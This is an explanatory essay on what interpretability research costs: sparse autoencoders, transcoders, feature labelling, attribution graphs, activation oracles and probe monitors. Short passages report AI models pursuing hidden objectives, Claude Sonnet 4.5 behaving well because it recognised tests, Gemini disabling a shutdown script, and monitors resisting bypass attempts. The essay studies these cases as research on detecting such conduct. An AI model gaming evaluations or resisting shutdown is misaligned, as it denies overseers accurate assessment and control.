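Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. The largest had 30 million features, and its training used about 16 billion tokens. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's size. If Haiku had the depth and width of Gemma 2 9B, training the largest transcoder would have taken about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 70% of GPT-3's training compute, and cost about $500,000.

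A cross-layer transcoder may still be a reasonable use of compute. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the same training compute, it matched separate transcoders on some measures and beat them on others, because it needed far fewer features to reach a given quality.

Sparse kernels are one of several methods that make the training more manageable. They are software that skips inactive features, and Gao and colleagues wrote some for GPT-4's SAEs. They save the most compute in the decoder, which holds most of a cross-layer transcoder's parameters. McDougall and colleagues say that compute then grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. It is unclear how much their released models benefited. They credit sparse kernels in their introduction, but say in an appendix that they didn't extend the method to JumpReLU, the activation rule of every released model. They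 add that they typically trained multi-layer models with BatchTopK, which does work with the kernels, and then converted them to JumpReLU. Ameisen and colleagues hadn't built such kernels, so their estimates don't include the saving.

A large transcoder doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so its parameters are split over many chips. This is called sharding, and it doesn't reduce the total arithmetic. Each chip holds some of the features and computes their part of the reconstruction, and the chips then add the parts together. At Anthropic, this addition moved more data between chips than it would have with separate transcoders, by a factor equal to the number of layers in the model, so the network could become the bottleneck.

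McDougall and colleagues also shortened training by building their multi-layer models from already trained single-layer ones. Joining the single-layer dictionaries directly produced many near-copies of the same feature, so they went through the layers in order and, whenever they picked a feature, ruled out the most similar one in each later layer. They began training with a high limit on active features and lowered it over 50,000 steps. In an example they published, the decoder patterns stayed fairly close to their starting values, which suggests that the single-layer features were a good approximation.

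Even with these savings, they trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. They don't say why, but they do call multi-layer models much more costly to train. A full cross-layer transcoder for the 27B model's 62 layers would need 1,953 decoder blocks. With 262,144 features at every layer, as in the larger of the suite's standard dictionaries, it would have 2.8 trillion parameters, about 100 times as many as the model itself. Training it at 16 bytes per parameter would fill the memory of more than 560 H100s. Google could easily have afforded a version with half a million features in total, at about 92 billion parameters, but this would leave only about 8,500 features for each layer.

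As a compromise, all five models got crosscoders, a related tool that here describes the activations of four layers together and needs only 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 decoder blocks.

### Partial and complete dictionaries

All these suites are partial, and the number of features in each depends on how much compute the researchers chose to use. The best-known attempt to go further on a commercial model is Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The share of dead features rose from 2% to 35% and then 65%. They thought they were probably still orders of magnitude short of all the features in that one layer. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had.

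This was a judgement, since they had no estimate of how many features exist and weren't sure that counting them was the right approach. Methods have also improved since then, and Gao and colleagues' largest SAE had far fewer dead features. But there is good reason to expect the compute needed to rise steeply. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens appears only about 16 times in 16 billion tokens, the most used to train any SAE in Gemma Scope. To find rarer features, researchers need a larger dictionary and more text, and compute is proportional to dictionary size times the amount of text.

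Training an SAE like the one in the worked example on the residual stream at each of Llama-3.1 8B's 32 layers takes about 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP in total, 1/2,700 of the compute that Meta used to train the model. Gao and colleagues' results for GPT-4 imply that SAE training compute grows as n^1.65, where n is the number of features. At that rate, dictionaries 120 times as large, with 16 million features per layer, would take as much compute as training Llama did. If sparse kernels cut the compute needed to a sixth, the same amount would still be enough for only about 47 million features per layer. Nobody knows whether Llama has that many features, and the exponent may be different for Llama or for dictionaries this large.

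At the other extreme, a dictionary for one kind of text can be very cheap. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, trained only on code, has a 40,960-feature SAE for each of the 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. Each trained on just 110 million tokens. By the usual rules, all 64 would cost about $50 if one run of the model supplied the activations for every layer, and about $900 if the model ran again for each SAE.

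A partial dictionary can show that a model represents a concept, which is enough for many studies. But it can't show that a concept is absent, because the SAE might have failed to learn its feature. A lab that wanted to rule out a hidden goal or deceptive plan by looking through features would need a much more complete dictionary.

### Who can afford it

The table puts these projects on a common basis, at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

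| Project | FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE on Llama-3.1 8B | 2.9 × 10^19 | $65 |
| 64 code-only SAEs on a 27B model | 2 × 10^19 to 4 × 10^20 | $50–$900 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, Gemma 2 2B | 3.8 × 10^20 | $850 |
| 256 dictionaries on Llama-3.1 8B | 1.3 × 10^21 to 6.6 × 10^21 | $3,000–$15,000 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, Gemma 2 9B | 6.9 × 10^21 | $15,500 |
| Gemma Scope | 6 × 10^22 | $135,000 |

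All the figures except Gemma Scope's cover only final runs. None of them includes storage or salaries, and a group doing this for the first time will probably have some failed runs as well. Still, a university group could pay for most of the projects in the table. A suite like Gemma Scope would be a large expense for such a group, but a small one for a company that spends billions of dollars a year on compute.

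Outsiders don't have to repeat this work when a suite is public. *Gemma Scope*, *Gemma Scope 2* and Llama Scope are all free to download. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), for example, used transcoders from Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and two individual contributors to study eleven models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. The researchers also trained some transcoders themselves.

Outsiders can also share the software. The open library *circuit-tracer* uses existing transcoders to compute how the features active on a given text affect one another and the model's output. Users can then change a feature and see whether the output changes as expected. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, published a joint project in which researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode replicated and extended the circuit-tracing work.

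This arrangement depends on someone continuing to pay for new suites. An SAE is trained for a particular model, so Gemma 3 needed a new suite even though Gemma 2 already had one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had made fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority, though it hoped others would find the suite useful.

The open suites described here cover models with up to about 30 billion parameters. Training an SAE on a larger commercial model requires its activations, but paying users of Claude or ChatGPT receive only the output. Anthropic withheld Claude 3 Sonnet's size and left the units off some of its charts for safety and competitive reasons. An outside group with $500,000 could train a cross-layer transcoder as large as Haiku's on an open model, but it would need Anthropic's permission to train one on Haiku.

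## What does it cost to interpret and use what has been found?

Training an SAE produces up to millions of features that are numbered but not named. Having a small language model name a million features and test the names costs roughly $10,000. That is usually more than the cost of training the SAE, but a lab pays it only once for each dictionary of features. Using the features to explain a single answer takes a few seconds of chip time and an hour or more of a researcher's time, and the work has to be repeated for each new answer. Monitoring live traffic adds to the cost of every user request. A probe adds far less than 1% to the cost of running the model, whereas a second model that reads the same conversation can add 25% or more.

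### Labelling features

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a labelling pipeline built at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The pipeline first runs the model being studied over 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature activates. For each feature, it then gives another language model 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature is active, with the activating tokens marked. That second model writes a short explanation, such as "verbs of returning or reversal".

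An explanation of a feature can sound right and still be wrong, so researchers score it. They give a language model the explanation and some new passages, only some of which activate the feature. In a test called detection, the model has to pick out the passages that activate it. In another called fuzzing, some passages have the wrong tokens marked, and the model has to identify the correctly marked ones.

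The cost of each step is

cost = features × tokens per feature × price per token

with separate prices for the tokens a model reads and those it writes. For a current price, one can use the bill of Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, who described features with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. Their costs fit a price of $0.25 per million tokens read and $2 per million written. The scoring rows below use Paulo and colleagues' token counts for 100 test passages. The first row adds 220 tokens of instructions to the 1,280 tokens of examples and assumes a 50-token answer.

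| Step | Tokens read per feature | Tokens written per feature | Cost for a million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 1,500 | 50 | $475 |
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $4,700 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $5,400 |
| Total | 38,100 | 539 | $10,600 |

Scoring takes more than 95% of the money, because testing an explanation properly needs many more passages than writing one.

Paulo and colleagues published similar figures for scoring, estimating that the two tests would cost about $12,600 per million features with Llama 3.1 70B. Their estimate of $200 for explaining looks low, because the 40 examples alone would cost about $440 at the price implied by their scoring figures. A model that reasons before it answers also writes more than 50 tokens, which raises the cost. Patel and colleagues paid about a tenth of a cent per feature on their larger graphs, or $1,000 per million, though this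 also covered sorting the features into groups.

The choice of model and test affects the cost much more than these details. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same two tests would have cost $117,000. An older test, which asks the model to predict how strongly the feature activates on every token, would have cost $187,000 with Llama and $2.2 million with Claude if run one token at a time. Paulo and colleagues found little reason to pay more for Claude's explanations, because they didn't score much higher than Llama's, although the team had tuned its instructions for Llama. The cheaper tests matched people's ratings about as well as the older one or better, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection, compared with 0.60 for the older test.

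Actual costs can exceed the formula's estimate. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the EleutherAI pipeline on 540 features and reports a cost of about $50, including $45 for scoring. The total works out to about 9 cents per feature, nearly nine times the figure in the table.

For comparison, training an SAE with a million features on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B would cost about $200 with 1.28 billion tokens, or $2,400 with the 16 billion that Google used for its million-feature SAEs. Labelling and scoring every feature therefore costs several times as much as finding them. For a dictionary the size of Anthropic's 30-million-feature transcoder for Haiku, labelling would cost about $14,000 and scoring another $300,000. Few projects need every feature labelled and scored, and a lab that wants to know how good its labels are on average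 can score a random 10,000 features for about $100.

Some features are hard to label no matter how much compute is used. In a 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never activated in the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. The choice of examples also affects the label. Using only the passages that activate a feature most strongly gives a precise explanation that misses the weaker cases, while sampling from the whole range can give one that is too vague to be useful.

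Another approach is to describe a feature by its effect on the model's output, which avoids searching through text for examples. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) estimates that such methods need 100 to 1,000 times less compute. This saves little money, because running an 8-billion-parameter model over 10 million tokens costs only about $0.36 at the chip prices used here. The approach is more helpful for features whose role is to promote certain words, because the contexts in which they activate may have nothing obvious in common.

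### Explaining one answer

A label describes when a feature activates but not what the model does with it. To find out how a model reached a particular answer, researchers such as Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph, which shows how the features active on one prompt influenced each other and the output.

They run the model on the prompt and use a transcoder to break each MLP's output into features. They then hold attention fixed, so that the graph takes as given which tokens the model drew information from. They also add error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. With these adjustments, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, error nodes and the tokens of the prompt. The weight of the edge from feature s to feature t is

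A = a × w

where a is how strongly s is active and w is how much a unit of s adds to the input of t.

One backward pass through the model gives all the edges leading into one feature, so the number of passes equals the number of active features. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of 100 active features per token. These passes don't calculate changes to the parameters, so they take at most about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. For a model with N parameters and a prompt of T tokens, a full graph then takes roughly

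(100 × T) × (2 × N × T) = 200 × N × T² FLOP

For a model with 9 billion parameters, at the usual chip speed and price, this gives:

| Prompt length | FLOP | Chip time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 7 × 10^14 | 3 seconds | less than a cent |
| 1,000 tokens | 1.8 × 10^18 | 2 hours | $4 |
| 100,000 tokens | 1.8 × 10^22 | 20,000 hours | $40,000 |

The compute required is proportional to the model's size but grows with the square of the prompt's length. Ameisen and colleagues can avoid most of this growth by starting at the output and tracing back only from the most influential features, which fixes the number of passes in advance.

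A larger dictionary adds little compute as long as the number of active features stays the same, but it can add work for whoever interprets the features, because they tend to be narrower. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. A researcher who wants a single "say 'during'" unit has to combine several features.

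Even a 20-token prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, so the next step is to prune it. The algorithm keeps the features that account for about 80% of the influence on the output and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Someone then has to read the pruned graph, which often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

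In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that understanding the circuits it found took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. Patel and colleagues estimate that fully annotating a graph takes a researcher one to two hours. Most of this time goes into sorting related features into groups, called supernodes, and naming them. If an hour of a researcher's time costs $100, the labour costs $100 to $200 per graph, while the computation costs less than a cent. Neuronpedia reported in 2025 that users had generated over 7,000 graphs on its site. Annotating all of them by hand would take one person roughly four to seven years.

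The hours spent studying a graph don't always produce an explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model chose B because B was marked as correct, but not how the model recognised the right year. That step happened in attention, which the method holds fixed. A graph also covers only one prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but finding the model's general method of addition means comparing many graphs, so answering a broad question takes a multiple of these hours.

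### Automating the reading

Patel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to group the features in a graph. It wrote a description of each feature from five example passages, sorted the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigned the rest in batches, and finally merged or dropped groups. This cost about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one with about 585.

They tested it on Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires first identifying Texas. For 97 of them, the automatic annotation included a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely and strengthening it made the answer more likely, which is good evidence that the model was using the group.

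On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the automatic groups did at least as well as the human ones. One of the two tests favours the automatic method, because a language model has to match groups to feature descriptions, and another language model made the automatic groups from those same descriptions. On the other test, which uses passages of text, the automatic groups scored 82% to 84% and the human ones 82%. But GPT-5 mini ignored where in the model and the prompt each feature was active, and its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to show the known structure.

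The low price makes it possible to search for interesting behaviour without a question in mind. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, which would cost about $50 at their quoted price. Annotating them by hand would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours. A stronger model then chose ten graphs for people to look at, and two were interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model being studied had written anything about water, apparently because it was about to name a river.

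In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Birardi and Paulo use fixed rules to group features instead. A language model writes prompts similar to the original, and the rules group features by how they respond across those prompts. The researchers then test whether the labels are right by swapping groups between prompts, with randomly chosen features as a control. The method takes more runs of the studied model, but a researcher can see exactly why two features were grouped together.

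AI agents can take over more of the investigation. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that starts from a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text". One agent compares activations on different sets of prompts and picks out features that distinguish them. Another proposes an explanation of a feature, writes 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 that shouldn't, runs them through the model, and revises the explanation for up to about five rounds.

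Explaining one feature this way took 13 calls to a language model and about 17,000 tokens. It cost $0.006 with a cheap model, 34 times as much as asking for a label once. With a frontier model, it would cost up to $0.13. An investigation of 50 features would therefore cost $0.30 to $6.50, plus the cost of finding them. Explaining a million features would cost $6,000 to $130,000, so the method makes more sense for features that someone already has a reason to care about.

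The benefit of the extra rounds is less clear. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, a revised explanation was best for 79% and 83% of features. But each original was compared with up to four revisions, and if all five explanations were equally good, a revision would be best 80% of the time by chance. With GPT-4o mini, a revision was best only 64% of the time. The agent's ability to find features and flag those with no single meaning may be more useful than its revisions.

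### Models that describe activations

Another way to avoid reading features is to train a language model to answer questions about activations directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a copy of the model they want to study. They insert the original model's activations into the copy's early layers, at the position of placeholder tokens, and follow them with a question in ordinary language. During training, the copy learns to answer questions about the original model's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words that came before or after the activations it received.

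Training the oracle used about 65 million tokens. It took 10 hours on an H100 for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on an H200 for Llama-3.3-70B, or about $20 and $180 at $2 per chip-hour. After that, each question costs about as much as a short question to the original model, well under a cent. The oracle works on fine-tuned versions of the model without further training, so a lab could reuse it to check successive versions.

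Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hide something. In one set, each model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four such tasks, oracles matched or beat every other method, including those that only prompt the model.

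An answer that is wrong four times out of five is only a lead, and checking it adds back some of the cost of the slower methods. The oracle also doesn't show which activations led to its answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with both the question-and-answer data and the word-prediction task used in training, and proposes using better conversations and activations from several layers at once. Such changes are cheap to try, at $20 to $180 a run.

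### Monitoring live traffic

A developer that wants to detect dangerous requests can train a probe on the model's activations or have a second model read the conversation. Running the probe takes less compute because the main model has already computed its activations to answer. The probe only multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, while the second model has to process the whole conversation again with its own parameters.

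Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give an example with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe that uses all of them takes

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 FLOP per token

By the 2-FLOP rule, a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes 8 billion FLOP per token, about 21,000 times as much. If the main model has 27 billion parameters, the classifier adds 15% to its compute and the probe adds less than a thousandth of 1%. (They describe their example as Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, but with the correct dimensions the probe would still take less than a million FLOP.)

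When a second model monitors the main model by reading everything once, the fraction it adds to the cost is roughly its size divided by the main model's. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to check Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25%, according to *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025). A monitor as capable as the main model could double the cost. The overhead reported for OpenAI's new monitoring is similar to the Haiku figure, at 20%.

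Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared monitors on prompts asking for help with biological weapons. Their better probes performed better than a separate classifier that adds 2% to compute, but worse than one that adds 9%. Retraining only the last layer of the main model, which adds about 4% in an illustrative estimate, did slightly better than a classifier that adds 25%. They hadn't yet tested any of these monitors against people trying to evade them.

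Companies now combine the two kinds of monitor. A probe checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a larger classifier, so the total is

cost = cost of the probe + share passed on × cost of the classifier

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe Anthropic's system, in which the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier during a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If running the classifier on all traffic would add 25% to compute, running it on 5.5% adds about 1.4%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the actual overhead as roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0, down from 23.7% for the first version.

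The system that uses less compute was also harder to bypass. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,700 hours, testers found one serious weakness, or 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation. Because this rate is based on a single case, the true rate could be several times higher or lower. The system refused 0.05% of requests in the trial month. Anthropic compares this with 0.38% for its first published system, but the versions in between refused only 0.04% to 0.07%, so the recent improvement is in compute use and robustness.

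Google DeepMind also uses probes to detect when users ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares these probes with language models given the same task. The error rates below are weighted averages in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks.

| Monitor | Weighted error |
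|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.71% |
| Simple linear probe | 6.18% |

On average, the selected probe performed almost as well as Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the probe's uncertain cases to Flash gave a lower error than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the error bars are wide and overlap. The gap between the probe and Flash was larger on some inputs, such as attack prompts that another model had rewritten to look harmless, where the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

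Developing the selected probe from the simple one took research, which a developer pays for before the monitor handles any traffic. Probes trained on short prompts often did badly on very long ones. Adding long prompts to the training data fixed this but made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues instead designed probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. They trained each design 100 times from different starting values to choose the best. AlphaEvolve, Google's system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, found another design that did equally well. A developer has to train, and ideally test, a new probe for each new model, but can reuse the design.

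For a large company, the overhead on requests adds up to more than all the one-time costs. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. A 23.7% overhead on that spending would be about $560 million, and a 1% overhead about $24 million. Even the 1% overhead would be about 30 times the cost of training Haiku's largest transcoder and labelling all 30 million of its features.

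## Does more compute buy better interpretability?

A team is short of compute only if it could do better work with more. In interpretability, whether more compute helps depends on the kind of work. More compute produces an SAE that has more features and reconstructs activations better, but there is much less evidence that the extra compute helps with practical tasks, such as catching a model that behaves well only during tests. When researchers already know what they are looking for, probes or other tools that need almost no compute have usually matched or beaten SAEs. SAEs have been more useful when researchers want to find things they hadn't thought to look for.

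### Reconstruction, readable features and practical tasks

Reconstruction error falls slowly as compute grows. In Gao and colleagues' results for GPT-4, a hundredfold increase in compute removed about a third of the reducible error. The practical value of that reduction is unclear. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. The team found designs with lower error but couldn't tell what the improvement would let anyone do while some error remained. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) raises a related problem: studying circuits means inserting SAEs at several layers at once, which may damage the model's predictions more than a single SAE does.

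A good reconstruction can also use the wrong features. Researchers can check this directly only on artificial data, where they know the true features because they built the data from them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, describes one such test with 128 true features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it used 20 features at a time, but only 23.4% when it used 50. The wrong setting caused a much larger drop than a small compute budget would explain, and nobody knows the right setting for a real model in advance.

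Some evidence suggests that scale makes features more readable. Gao and colleagues' measures of feature quality, including how well short explanations predicted when a feature would activate, generally improved as their SAEs grew. But a high score isn't always good evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. In an experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, SAEs trained on language models with random parameters, which haven't learned anything, got average scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real models in several settings.

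Practical tasks give a harder test, provided that researchers also try the best low-compute method on them. Nanda and colleagues call these proxy tasks, because success at them with today's models stands in for the real goal of making future models safe. They would also use proxy tasks to judge attempts at a complete explanation.

### SAEs against cheaper methods

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on classification, the task that probes perform. They expected the SAEs' readable features to help most when training examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test data differed from the training data. SAE probes sometimes performed best on a single dataset, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

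Other studies reported better results for SAEs, and the choice of baseline may explain part of the disagreement. A classifier must combine the activations of many tokens into one answer. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, one favourable study on Gemma compared SAE classifiers with ordinary ones that saw only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried ordinary probes that learn how much weight to give each token, and the SAEs' apparent advantage shrank. The two studies also differed in other ways, so the baseline may not explain all of the disagreement.

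Google DeepMind's team had a similar hope, predicting that a classifier built on a few readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe. The team tested this on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and the ordinary probes generalised better. Nanda and colleagues write that the prediction seems to have been mostly false, and that SAEs did similarly badly at unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model).

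In March 2025 the team decided to put less into SAE research. It still thought SAEs were powerful tools for discovery, but not useful enough to justify what the field was investing in them. A shortage of compute doesn't seem to have been the reason, because the team still released the huge Gemma Scope 2 suite that December.

SAEs have also done badly at steering, which means adding a pattern to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One benchmark measures how well a method controls which language Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers in. A simple method takes the model's average activations on text in the target language, subtracts the average for other text, and adds the difference to its activations as it writes. This scored 84.5 on a measure that combines using the right language with staying relevant, while the same calculation on SAE features scored 42.3.

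The difference in cost is even larger. By the rules above, running an 8-billion-parameter model over 1,000 passages of 100 tokens to find such a pattern costs less than a cent, compared with about $65 for training one SAE. But Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the simple method worked at layer 20 and the SAE at layer 25. The difference in layers may therefore explain part of the performance gap.

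Results can also depend on details as small as the wording of a prompt. One method based on sentiment circuits in Gemma 2 2B improved the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, on film reviews by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 points with another.

These studies tested SAEs of ordinary sizes. A much larger SAE might do better on the same tasks, but it would have to beat methods that need very little compute. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known, and trying a simple steering pattern before spending compute on an SAE. They find SAEs more compelling when researchers want to reuse one set of features for many questions or don't yet know what to ask.

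### Where looking inside a model helped

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this kind of open-ended search in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective: exploiting errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, using methods that included SAEs, attempts to provoke odd behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

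This is good evidence that outsiders need more than chat access to audit a model. It is weaker evidence for putting more compute into SAEs, because the successful teams had several tools and could search the training data. Training an SAE on one layer also takes little compute, so access was scarcer than compute in this experiment.

Later that year, Anthropic began using interpretability in its pre-release checks. Its alignment tests found a misalignment rate of 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team found a pattern in the model's activations associated with recognising a test and subtracted it, the misalignment rate rose to roughly 8%. Without access to the activations, Anthropic might have accepted the 0% result as accurate.

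The tool that worked best again needed little compute. The researchers derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs didn't beat it. Nanda and colleagues think the case supports trying simple methods first, and also note that the team succeeded with a very incomplete understanding of the model.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Google DeepMind studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving maths problems. Nanda and colleagues say that methods using the model's internals were expensive to apply to such a model, so the team began by reading its written reasoning. Gemini appeared to be confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

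That method works only if a model writes down the reasoning that matters. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This finding comes from the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, researchers will have to rely more on activations.

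Lindsey's team has also spent more time investigating real incidents, including cyberattacks Claude carried out against people and systems. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. They make interpretability more valuable than it was in 2025, although some of the tools they need may still take little compute.

### Complete explanations, cheap tools or new ideas

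Researchers disagree about what would help most. Some still aim for a complete explanation of how a model works. Leo Gao, who led the study of GPT-4's SAEs, has defended this ambitious approach, and *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes its aim as a full understanding of the network from the bottom up. The main argument for it is that a partial account, like a partial dictionary, can miss the part that matters.

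A complete explanation is also the goal that could use the most compute. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every feature in Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model had. Even that much might not be enough. Nanda and colleagues see no sign that the error in SAEs will go away. They add that when a researcher disables one part of a model, other parts can compensate, which obscures what the disabled part was doing. Current models also use tools and work through many steps, so there is much more to explain than a single answer. Nanda and colleagues can't rule out that the ambitious approach will succeed with more time and investment, but they see it as one bet among several.

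Nanda and colleagues prefer simple tools tied to a practical task. They start with prompting, probes and steering, and develop something more complicated only if those fail. For open-ended work, they aim to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising. They note that this approach may especially suit people outside the big companies, since simple techniques tend to need less compute.

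One commenter on the post objected that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important scientific breakthroughs will be useful. Newton couldn't have justified mechanics by its effects over the next ten years. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh argues that a model trained to describe activations can invent the thoughts it is supposed to report.

Judging tools by their results also raises a technical concern. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an experiment that changed a model's answer by activating a pathway the model didn't normally use. The intervention worked, but it would have misled anyone who took it as an explanation of the model's usual behaviour.

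Nanda and colleagues accept part of the first objection. They think some of the field should follow its curiosity, but they expect that too many researchers already do because they enjoy it. Anthropic's team has moved somewhat in the same direction as Nanda's. For years it mainly tried to explain models completely. Lindsey writes that it now focuses more on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new ways of describing a model's thinking. The team hasn't dropped SAEs, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called a valuable tool in June.

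A third possibility is that the field mostly lacks good ideas and people to work on them. In a recent example from October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had believed. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and car fronts, and for years researchers treated it as a standard example of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V-shaped outline common to both.

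In 2023, Cammarata led a project at OpenAI that could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, with modern AI tools, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the same model appear to have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, the preliminary figure is about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately).

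If this holds up, researchers could skip some of the expensive dictionaries, because a model's neurons are already trained. Explaining both poles of each of Qwen3-32B's roughly 1.6 million neurons, and testing the explanations, would cost about $35,000 at the labelling prices given earlier. Most of that would pay for a language model to read examples, so researchers would still need compute, but more of it for explaining neurons and less for training dictionaries.

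Other researchers are more cautious. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Nanda thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and notes that a harmless-looking neuron could contribute to a harmful plan when combined with others. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). These figures can all be right, because researchers could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how millions of them work together.

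Few people work on interpretability. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse-engineering models, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) gives 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability. For much of this work, a skilled researcher costs more than the chips they need. At $100 an hour, one researcher costs about $200,000 a year, while the final training runs of Gemma Scope, a suite that hundreds of people can use, cost an estimated $135,000.

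### When AI agents run the experiments

AI agents change this comparison because a lab can get more of them by buying compute. Suppose an experiment needs one $65 SAE and a day of a researcher's time, at $800. Compute is less than 8% of the cost, so doubling the compute budget without hiring anyone would achieve little. If an agent can do the day's work using $20 of compute, the experiment costs $85, all of it for compute.

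The $20 is only an illustration, but it shows how quickly demand could grow. A thousand agents each running one such experiment a day would use about $31 million of compute a year. That would be around 0.25% of what Anthropic was spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

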